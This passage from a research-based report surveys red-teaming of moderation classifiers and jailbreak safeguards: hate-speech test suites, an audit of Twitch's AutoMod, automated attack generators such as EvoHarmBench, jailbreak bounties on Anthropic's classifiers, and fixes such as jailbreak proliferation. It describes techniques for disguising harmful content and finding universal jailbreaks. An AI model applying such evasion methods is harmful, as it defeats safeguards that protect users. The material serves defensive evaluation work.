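Because the groups appeared equally often, the suite could also show whether a classifier protected some groups less well than others. One research classifier was right on 35% of the cases about women and roughly 70% of those about every other group. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found similar differences under deliberate attack. Small changes to a text fooled a classifier substantially more easily when the text was about some groups than when it was about others. The effectiveness of repairs also varied substantially by group, so engineers who have fixed a weakness for one group should check the others separately.

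### What a suite leaves out

A test suite can only find the weaknesses its writers thought to test for. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it is generally strong. They also point out that the suite is static, so it can't detect problems caused by changes in language.

Over the four text rounds, the classifier built by Vidgen and colleagues improved from 60% to 95% on HateCheck. Yet in the emoji experiment, a classifier trained on the data from those rounds got most of the entries wrong. HateCheck contained no test for emoji, so its scores could not have revealed this weakness.

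The 95% probably overstated the classifier's performance even on text. Two researchers worked on both projects, and the list of weaknesses that annotators used in the second round overlapped with those HateCheck covers. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found only 21 matching sentences. The risk of an inflated score grows after a suite is published, because developers can train on its cases, or on close imitations, and raise their scores without improving the classifier. A company should keep part of its own suite away from the engineers who train the classifier.

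Test suites can be extended once somebody notices what is missing. Kirk and colleagues wrote a suite of 3,930 cases to test emoji, including pairs that differed only in whether a word or an emoji carried part of the meaning. Perspective was right 98% of the time when a group's name was written out, but only 14% of the time when an emoji replaced it. Since nothing else in the pairs changed, the emoji almost certainly caused the drop.

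Adding languages to a test suite is harder because some tests can't be translated directly. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out the English tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, since most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The tests for altered spelling also had to be redesigned for Arabic and Mandarin.

### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

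Outsiders can rarely run tests like these on a platform's own classifier, because they would have to post hateful content where people could see it. The live-streaming site Twitch is an exception. Anyone can open a channel there, and its AutoMod tool screens each channel's chat using settings the streamer chooses. Researchers can post hateful test messages in a channel with no audience without hurting anyone.

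In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) describe an automated test of Twitch's AutoMod that they ran in the winter of 2024–25 with the hate filters set to maximum. One bot posted over 107,000 comments from four research datasets, a second recorded which comments appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's reasons for blocking the rest. Twitch kept banning their bots, apparently as suspected fraud, and they eventually created 30 developer accounts.

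AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall. It did best on the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues' attack rounds, where it caught 41%. It caught 19% of real comments that annotators had unanimously rated offensive, and only 6% and 7% of the comments in two collections of implied hate.

To find out why, the researchers took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the target group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod then correctly blocked all of them. The comments had been hateful before the change too, but AutoMod blocked them only once they contained a slur.

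They also tested whether AutoMod blocked harmless text. They picked 20 phrases that were sensitive but not slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write educational or empowering statements that used them. Twitch's guidelines explicitly allow words to be used in an empowering way. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum. It therefore missed most hate that avoided certain words and blocked most harmless text that included them.

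A filter that depends on particular words is also easy to get around by disguising them. The researchers applied six kinds of light disguise to 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod had caught in plain form. Recall fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the disguise. AutoMod still caught nearly every disguised form of the most notorious slurs. Presumably somebody at Twitch had worked through those variants by hand, which is feasible for a few words but not for a whole vocabulary.

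Making the filter stricter than its lowest active setting improved performance by only about 1%. As with the images that Bluesky missed, changing the threshold does little if the classifier isn't measuring the right thing.

AutoMod may well catch more than 22% of the hate in ordinary Twitch chat, because three of the four datasets consist of implied hate or of text written to fool classifiers. The comments were also all in English, Shukla and colleagues posted them one at a time without a real conversation, and Twitch may have improved the tool since. But difficult datasets can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave seven openly available language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge a set of similar comments, the models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 24%. Live chat has to be screened almost instantly and at low cost, which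 may be why Twitch was not using similar models.

### Having software write the attacks

Test suites are fast but find only known problems, so finding new ones has depended on human attack rounds, which are slow. Automated generation might let software search for new failures continuously, and cheaply enough for a company to repeat the search for every version.

The basic method is a loop in which one language model writes attacks, a classifier scores the results, and the attacker gets a reward for each success. *Active Attacks* (2025) traces this design to work from 2022 and describes its main difficulty, which is that the attacker tends to find one trick that works and repeat it. Each repeat gets the same reward as the first success, so the reward does nothing to discourage repetition, even though the repeats are nearly worthless to a red team.

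Researchers have tried several ways to get more varied attacks. Some add a reward for novelty. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains a group of attackers instead of one. Another method keeps a grid with one cell for each kind of attack and stores only the best attack found for each cell, so a very successful attack can replace only others of its own kind.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used the grid method on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. Earlier work by the same project had found more varied weaknesses with the grid than with a standard evolutionary search, which keeps only the strongest attacks. The 2026 paper found that robustness did not rise steadily from one generation to the next, so a company that upgrades the model behind its classifier may reopen old gaps.

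Nearly all of this work is about attacking chatbots. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), another example, requires the search to achieve variety and coverage within a fixed number of queries. There is much less research on classifiers that moderate what people post.

### Looking for new types of attack

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, set a more demanding goal for testing moderation classifiers. A generated comment had to fool the classifier and be harmful in a way that none of the starting examples were, so new wordings of the same insult would not count.

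It is difficult to score software on finding unknown types of harm, so the researchers tested whether it could find a known type that they had left out of its examples. They used a public collection of online comments labelled with five types of harm: identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit content. To test for threats, for example, they gave the software 25 harmful comments that contained no threats, and it had to turn them into new harmful comments. The researchers then counted how many of the new comments got past Perspective, how many were threats, and how many were threats that got past Perspective. They did the same for the other four types.

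| Method | Fooled the classifier | Belonged to the hidden type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for synonyms | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Polyjuice, an older tool that rewrites sentences | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5.4% |
| Discover-Adapt, a large language model in two steps | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1.2–5% |

In Discover-Adapt, the researchers' own method, a language model first lists types of harm that might occur in an online forum, then rewrites a comment to fit one of them while making it harder to detect. Discover-Adapt produced more variety than Polyjuice but fooled the classifier less often. For every method in the table, fewer than 6% of cases both added variety and fooled the classifier.

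When Discover-Adapt failed, the model had usually either just paraphrased the original comment or written something that had little to do with the type of harm it was supposed to show. Lal and colleagues note that human attackers also have the second problem, since some comments are a poor starting point for some types of harm.

These low figures are uncertain. Each one comes from samples of 50 comments, so 5% is two or three comments. Another language model labeled whether each comment belonged to the hidden type, and its labels matched human labels between 76% and 86% of the time, so a few of the apparent discoveries may be labeling errors.

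A more basic problem with the test is that the hidden type was new to the software but not to Perspective, which already has scores for things like identity attacks and profanity. Moving from insults to threats therefore gave the attacker no particular advantage. In the results for identity attacks, about 22% of Discover-Adapt's comments fooled the classifier and 26% were of the hidden type. If the two were unrelated, about 5.6% of comments would do both, and the actual figure was 5%. For the other four types, the overlap was below what chance would predict. A type of harm that the classifier's developers had never thought of might be much easier to exploit, but an experiment built on known labels can't measure that.

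### What has improved since

The language model behind Discover-Adapt and most of the classifiers described above are long out of date. Newer research has made automated attacks far more effective, though mainly at disguising known types of content.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,002 real posts that moderation on Chinese platforms missed and users later reported. The posts included pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising meant to lure users elsewhere. Software grouped them into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises, much as a red team sorts its successful attacks into failure archetypes.

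For each cluster, the software searches for a single rewriting method that works on every post. A language model rewrites the posts, and the moderation model under test classifies the results. Another step checks that a reader could still recognise the harmful meaning, because deleting everything harmful is an easy way to get a post past a classifier. The software then analyses why some attempts failed and proposes a revised method, which it keeps only if the score for the whole cluster goes up. This process repeats for 12 rounds.

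By the end, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten posts got past seven leading language models and kept their meaning. The attack succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 73% each. All three have since been superseded, but they were far more capable than anything Vidgen or Ziegler had attacked. Abuse was the hardest content to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%, and pornography the easiest, with 91.7%. Most of the gains came in the first few rounds, so an attacker wouldn't need many.

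This improves on the work of Lal and colleagues because the attacks start from disguises that real people have used, and a successful attack yields a reusable bypass instead of a single sentence that happens to work. That makes the result more worrying, but also more useful to a defender, who can work on the whole method at once.

To test whether ordinary training data would help, Jian and colleagues also trained three small models on real moderation data from platforms. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, barely changed for another (91.2% to 91.4%), and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. This fits the results of the human rounds, where the large gains came from examples that people had written against the classifier itself.

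The benchmark covers only Chinese. It contains no permitted posts, so some of the difference between models may come from how readily each one blocks. Software also did most of the judging. People agreed with its judgment on about 84% of the rewrites it had counted as still harmful, although Jian and colleagues found that it underestimated harm more often than it overestimated it. An attacker on a real platform might not get 12 rounds of clear feedback on hundreds of posts before being suspended.

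*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) addresses the other half of the task, finding new types of harm, which EvoHarmBench does not attempt. It searches real posts that advertise illegal goods and services instead of inventing posts. A language model labels each post from a list of known categories, but it may propose a new category when none fits. In a second step, a language model merges the proposals into a consistent list. This produced eight new categories, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy.

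These are more convincing discoveries than comments that match a hidden label, because people were actually posting the content. But the method can find a category only after someone has started using it, and only in posts that the platform has collected for analysis. It could still save a red team a lot of time. The team could run automated attacks on a new category as soon as it appears, before many users have worked out how to disguise it. Nobody seems to have published a test of the two methods together.

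## What a test that finds nothing can prove

A red team that keeps attacking the same classifier may eventually find no bypasses in a round, and the company would then like to say that the classifier is secure. The strength of the evidence for that claim depends partly on how many attempts the testers made and partly on how closely they resembled real attackers, which is harder to measure than the number of attempts.

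### The 3/n bound

Suppose n attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance that they all fail is then (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 1%, for example, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out any success rate at which all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

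After 3,000 failed attempts, the bound is 0.1%. If users make 10 million attempts, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 successes. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 attempts can't show that. To lower the bound to one success in 10 million attempts, the team would need 30 million failed attempts.

The same reasoning works for hours. If a team finds no bypass in 3,000 hours, the upper bound is one bypass per 1,000 hours of similar work. Both bounds hold only if the testers recognise every success. If their grading software misses half of the successes, the bound doubles to one bypass per 500 hours.

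### Why real attempts count for less

Real attempts are rarely independent, because testers repeat one another. A team that makes 3,000 attempts may have had only 30 ideas and tried each in 100 wordings. If the classifier blocks nearly every wording of an idea it recognises, the team has run closer to 30 tests than 3,000. The bound is then 3/30, so up to one in ten of the ideas such testers come up with could still work. A team that finds no bypass should therefore report how many different ideas it tried.

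Users also adapt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get two models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts. A clean result on 3,000 prompts written in advance is therefore poor evidence about a user who learns from each refusal.

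The largest problem is that attackers share methods. Suppose only one attempt in 10 million succeeds, but the person who made it posts the method on a forum. The next 10,000 people copy it, and most of them succeed. Even a test that measured the original success rate perfectly would not have shown this. The damage then depends mainly on how soon somebody finds the first method that works and how long it keeps working.

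### Estimating what testers have missed

If a test has found some failures, the team can use them to estimate how many kinds remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the basic method from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of attempts. The result is the estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind.

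Suppose 10,000 attempts find 12 kinds of bypass, of which 6 appeared once, 3 appeared twice and 3 appeared more often. The chance that the next attempt finds a 13th kind is about 6 in 10,000, and another 10,000 similar attempts should find at most about six new kinds. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed with a related formula by the statistician Anne Chao. The estimated minimum number of unseen kinds is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here that is 36/6, so at least six kinds probably remain. If every kind had appeared many times, both estimates would be close to zero, and the team would have good reason to try a different way of searching.

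These estimates don't help when a test finds no failures. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero whether the team made ten attempts or ten million, so the team has to use 3/n instead. The estimates also depend on how the team sorts its hits, since very fine categories make every hit look unique. And they cover only what the team could have found by continuing with the same methods. Four rounds of attacks on a hate-speech classifier left open a gap in moderating emoji that more plain-text attempts would never have revealed.

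*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn from failed attempts. A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may still work one time in 10,000. The researchers measured this probability for each prompt and studied how the highest probability in a set rises as the set grows.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (10⁻³). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts tends to shrink the exponent by the same proportion. The best of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of 2.25 and work about once in 180 tries. The best of 100,000 should work about once in 49. A team that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no successes,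 yet it could predict that a set of 100,000 would contain a prompt that works 2% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitting the trend to the ten most promising prompts in each small set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the best of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Some of the others must have been far off, because the average error across all settings was about a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

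Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, not of any answer useful to an attacker. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained, while the most popular models handle billions of queries a day. More importantly, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. The method therefore accounts for the larger scale of real use, but not for users who adapt and share bypasses. A team testing a content classifier could try something similar with the lowest scores among its forbidden test items, since those items came closest to getting through.

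### Three tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has repeatedly invited outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that would get detailed answers to every question on a list.

| | Prototype bounty | Public challenge (February 2025) | Bounty on the 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
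| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours | 1,736 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8, all on chemical weapons | 8 |
| Help for participants | One retry with feedback | Automatic grading | Sample questions and grading criteria |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to test the prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and 183 were active. The researchers estimated the hours spent from usage logs, and the true total could plausibly be from 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics.

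That is a strong result, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a real product. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let users receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a test of the classifier, but an attacker would still have received the text, so the test did find a failure in the system as a whole.

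By the 3/n rule, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours of similar work. This limit assumes that hours from different people can be added together, but the active participants averaged only about 26 hours each. If one person needs 100 hours of sustained work to find a universal jailbreak, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours may never find one.

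For the public challenge, Anthropic put a version of the system that covered only chemical weapons online for a week. In all, 13,960 people tried it, and the usual figure of 339 participants counts only those who got past at least one question. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. How many of the four count as successes depends on the criterion. Anthropic judged that only one, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak, and it considered another borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of an answer.

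A single success proves that a universal jailbreak existed for that version, but no number of failures can prove that none exists. The success does not prove that the version was weaker than the prototype. If people could find a universal jailbreak for the prototype at the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time. The challenge was also easier for attackers than normal use would be. They could learn from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users.

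### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four systems, the last of which is the successor in the table above. Besides universal jailbreaks, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
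| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, so they are probably more robust. The evidence that the final version is better than the two before it is much weaker. At the three systems' combined rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal one vulnerability or none about half the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, all of which may have improved the attacks.

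Participants in the bounty on the two-stage version found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is a good reason to be cautious about the final version, for which testers also found none, but in about a third as many attempts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but doesn't mention that outside experts had found them for its predecessor.

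Measured in hours, the final version's result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work. This is a weaker bound than the prototype's because the test was shorter. The final version's advantage is that it passed while refusing almost no ordinary traffic. Anthropic can therefore reasonably say that the system is usable and that bounty hunters find it hard to break, but these tests don't show that a well-equipped team of experts would fail.

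### Expert hours

Some testers measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is useful even for systems that fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new method.

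Both figures are for biological misuse, which companies defend against especially well. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that publishes only its best figure could therefore make its defences as a whole look much stronger than they are. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

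The number of expert hours an attack takes also depends on the experts' access and tools. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during testing. An outsider without this help would probably need much longer. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built software that improved a weaker attack step by step until it was an effective universal jailbreak. As software does more of the search, attacks will take fewer human hours even if the classifier stays the same, so hour counts from 2025 may overstate the human work an attack takes now.

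According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the tests don't measure how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak they don't include.

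### A clean result and a bypass within days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak. This was an unusually good result given AISI's earlier record.

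By 12 June, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and classed the bypass as minor. The bypass does not contradict the earlier tests, because a narrow bypass can exist where no universal one does. But anyone who took "no universal jailbreak" to mean that the safeguards could not be bypassed at all would have been wrong within three days.

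The well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers came from other models and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic's view is that persuading the model to continue after a refusal counts as a jailbreak only if the user also gets past the separate classifiers and obtains meaningful help with something dangerous.

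To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that helped a model find a famous software flaw before anyone knew about it would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

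This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it's less suitable for deciding whether a test was clean. A jailbreak that yields only harmless information today may reveal a moderation gap that someone can use for worse purposes later. The company also has an interest in a definition that excludes most of what outsiders find. A red team that reports finding nothing should say how severe a bypass had to be to count.

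## From a reported bypass to a working block

Once an operator knows about a bypass, its engineers have to block it without blocking people who have done nothing wrong. They can write a rule that matches the text they have seen, add examples to a language model's prompt, rewrite the policy the model reads, or retrain the classifier. The quickest fixes tend to be the narrowest, and users who find one version blocked often try another.

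### Four kinds of fix

The simplest fix is a blocklist or a pattern rule. A blocklist holds exact words, links or image hashes. A pattern rule, or regular expression, matches any text that fits a pattern, such as a certain phrase with any symbol between its letters. An engineer can write a rule in minutes, knows exactly what it will match, and can run it on every post with very little computation. But people can easily get around the rule by changing the wording, as the audit of Twitch's AutoMod found.

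Wrong matches also add up as rules accumulate. Suppose a platform that receives 10 million posts a day has added 1,000 rules over the years, and each one wrongly matches one permitted post in a million. Any single rule would seem acceptable, but together they could flag 10,000 permitted posts a day.

If the classifier is a language model, engineers can instead put labelled examples of the bypass in its prompt. This needs no training, and the model may recognise posts that resemble the examples without matching them word for word. Every example makes the prompt longer and each decision slower, so the prompt can include only a few. Engineers can store thousands of examples and insert only those most similar to the item under review.

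Engineers can also rewrite the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that take a written policy and an item as input and decide whether the item breaks the policy. A traditional classifier infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples instead of a written policy, so changing a rule means retraining the classifier. With the newer models, an engineer can add a paragraph about a bypass to the policy, and the model will use it in its next decision. OpenAI recommends these models for harms that are still changing and for cases where developers have few examples, as they usually do just after somebody reports a bypass.

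These models are slow and expensive to run. OpenAI has an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and in some launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. To reduce this load in areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier selects the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates. If the small classifier gives a bypass a low score, the item never reaches Safety Reasoner, and rewriting Safety Reasoner's policy won't help. Engineers therefore need to find out which stage failed before they choose a fix.

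A policy also doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger downloadable model did this for 46.3% of texts and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. The test is harsh, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would pass only about 47% of the time. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the downloadable models.

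Retraining has traditionally been the slowest fix because people had to collect and label the training examples. It can also change decisions about unrelated content, so engineers have to rerun their test suites. But a retrained classifier has the best chance of recognising variants that nobody has reported yet.

| Fix | Likely speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist or pattern rule | Minutes to hours | Exact copies and close imitations | Wrong matches that add up across many rules |
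| Examples in a prompt | Hours | Similar items | Longer, slower decisions |
| Rewritten policy | Hours | Anything the model recognises from the description | High running costs, uneven accuracy |
| Retraining | Hours to months, depending on the data | Often includes unseen variants | Unexpected changes elsewhere |

The speeds in the table are rough estimates, because companies publish few figures. In 2021, Meta announced Few-Shot Learner and said the system could start acting on a new type of harmful content within weeks instead of months. In 2023, OpenAI said that using GPT-4 for moderation could shorten a cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither figure measures how long it takes to repair a bypass. In 2025, OpenAI said only that Safety Reasoner lets it update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

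### Multiplying one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well engineers could block a whole class of attacks on a chatbot after seeing a single successful example. They noted that outsiders had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. If no defence will hold for long, it makes sense to get better at repairing them quickly.

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six kinds of attack. Some steer a long conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, some write the request in code, and some hide it inside a harmless-looking writing task. Each kind has a known form, which the defence gets examples of, and a variant it has not seen. For instance, the coded attack's variant uses a different code, and the writing task's variant asks for a different type of document. The researchers used separate sets of 100 harmful requests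 for the examples, the test on known forms and the test on variants, so a defence could not succeed by memorising the requests.

One example is too few to train a classifier, so the researchers had a language model generate more. The model first summarised the trick in the example, then wrote a new prompt that used the same trick to make a different harmful request. They ran this 1,000 times for each kind of attack and called the process "jailbreak proliferation".

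Some of the generated prompts were poor copies. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had turned into a request for a household device that warns people in an emergency. Unless someone removes prompts like this, the classifier will train on harmless requests labelled as attacks.

Peng and colleagues gave the examples and copies to five defences. Four of them screen prompts before the chatbot answers, and the fifth changes the prompt.

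| Defence | Use of the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains on them and an equal number of ordinary prompts | Best on both known forms and variants |
| Pattern rules | A language model writes rules that match them | Strong on known forms, much weaker on variants |
| Similarity classifier | Converts prompts into numbers that represent their meaning, then separates attacks from ordinary prompts statistically | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
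| Examples in the prompt | Shows the classifier the five most similar attacks | Lost less of its effect on variants |
| Added reminder | Adds text to the user's prompt that neutralised a similar attack | Sometimes did better on variants than on known forms |

After retraining on one observed example of each kind of attack, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on known forms and by 93.6% on variants. An attack that used to work half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts in its known form and about 3 times in 100 as a variant.

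That is an impressive result from so little evidence. But if 3 in 100 attempts still succeed, a persistent attacker would get through, so the operator would also need to watch for accounts that keep getting blocked.

When the classifier trained only on the observed examples, repeated to fill the training set, attacks of both forms together succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 copies of each kind, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Switching from the weakest to the strongest language model for writing the copies helped less, reducing successful attacks by about 40%. When time is short, generating more copies is probably a better first step than looking for a better model to write them.

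Retraining barely increased refusals of ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues had set the threshold so that the system would refuse as many of its training prompts as before. But they acknowledge that the ordinary prompts in training and testing came from the same public collection, which probably helped keep refusals low. A company whose users write differently might see more wrong refusals.

The chatbots, classifiers and attacks in the experiment are now long out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers chose the variants in advance. Nobody studied the repaired classifier and tried to beat it, as a real attacker would. The experiment also assumes that the company can recognise a successful attack after the chatbot has answered. Peng and colleagues warn that quick repair is not enough where a single answer could do serious damage.

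### Why pattern rules missed the variants

Pattern rules did almost as well as the retrained classifier on known attacks, cutting the attack success rate more than 15-fold after one example. They did much worse on variants, partly because of how the researchers produced the variants.

A language model tried to write a rule for every observed attack and every generated copy, with up to five attempts at each and feedback after every failure. The researchers kept a rule if it matched the attack it was written for and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. The instructions asked for rules that would also cover similar attacks, but the procedure didn't test whether they did. A rule that matched one distinctive phrase could pass both checks, and a broader rule was more likely to fail by matching a harmless prompt.

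A rule also matches characters, and a variant can use the same trick while changing nearly all of them. A request in a new code may share no words with the original, so a rule that recognises the first code can miss it. Collecting more copies of the original attack doesn't solve this, because they only produce more rules for attacks that resemble it.

The retrained classifier started from a language model that had already learned something about codes, writing tasks and harmful subjects. Training on the copies could therefore teach it to recognise disguised harmful requests more generally, instead of only one disguise. This is probably why its performance dropped less on variants, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

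Pattern rules are still useful in the first few hours. When a bypass spreads on a forum, many people paste the text exactly as they found it, and a narrow rule will stop them while engineers retrain the classifier.

### Keeping up with gradual change

Even a well-trained classifier gets worse if people change what they write, because the content it classifies becomes less like the content it was trained on. Researchers call this drift.

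In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured drift with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary prompts dated from February to December 2023. All the jailbreaks were universal and written by hand. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Having people label every week's prompts to retrain the detector would be far too expensive for a popular chatbot, so Piet and colleagues tried letting the detector label its own training data. People labelled only the first month's prompts. After that, the current detector labelled each week's new prompts. The researchers treated those labels as correct and trained the next detector on everything collected so far.

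| Training method | Jailbreaks missed, with 0.1% of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| First month only | About 4% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 0.3% |

The 4% is an average over the whole test period, which is why it is lower than the 5.5% at the end.

A detector can improve by learning from its own labels because a jailbreak usually changes a little at a time. If users replace one paragraph of a well-known jailbreak, the detector still recognises the rest and labels the prompt correctly. The next version of the detector learns from that label that the new paragraph is also a warning sign, and can rely on it when users later replace another paragraph.

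This process needs enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. In one test, a detector that started with only one week of human-labelled data and retrained every two months did no better than one that never retrained. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about. Misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly more than with no retraining, probably because uncertain labels are the most likely to be wrong.

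The dataset was also easier than real traffic in two ways. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts were built by combining 76 jailbreaks with many harmful requests, so the same jailbreaks kept recurring after a detector had learned them. And about one prompt in six was a jailbreak, far more than most operators would see.

The second difference matters a lot for self-labelling. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of the 19,650 ordinary prompts would add only about 20 false examples to the 3,900 real jailbreaks. But if an operator received a million prompts, of which 1,000 were jailbreaks, a detector with the same error rates would label 997 jailbreaks correctly and flag 999 ordinary prompts by mistake. About half of the examples labelled as jailbreaks in the operator's next training set would then be ordinary prompts. The operator could avoid this by having people check the roughly 2,000 flagged prompts, which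 is far less work than checking a million.

### When a new attack looks nothing like the old ones

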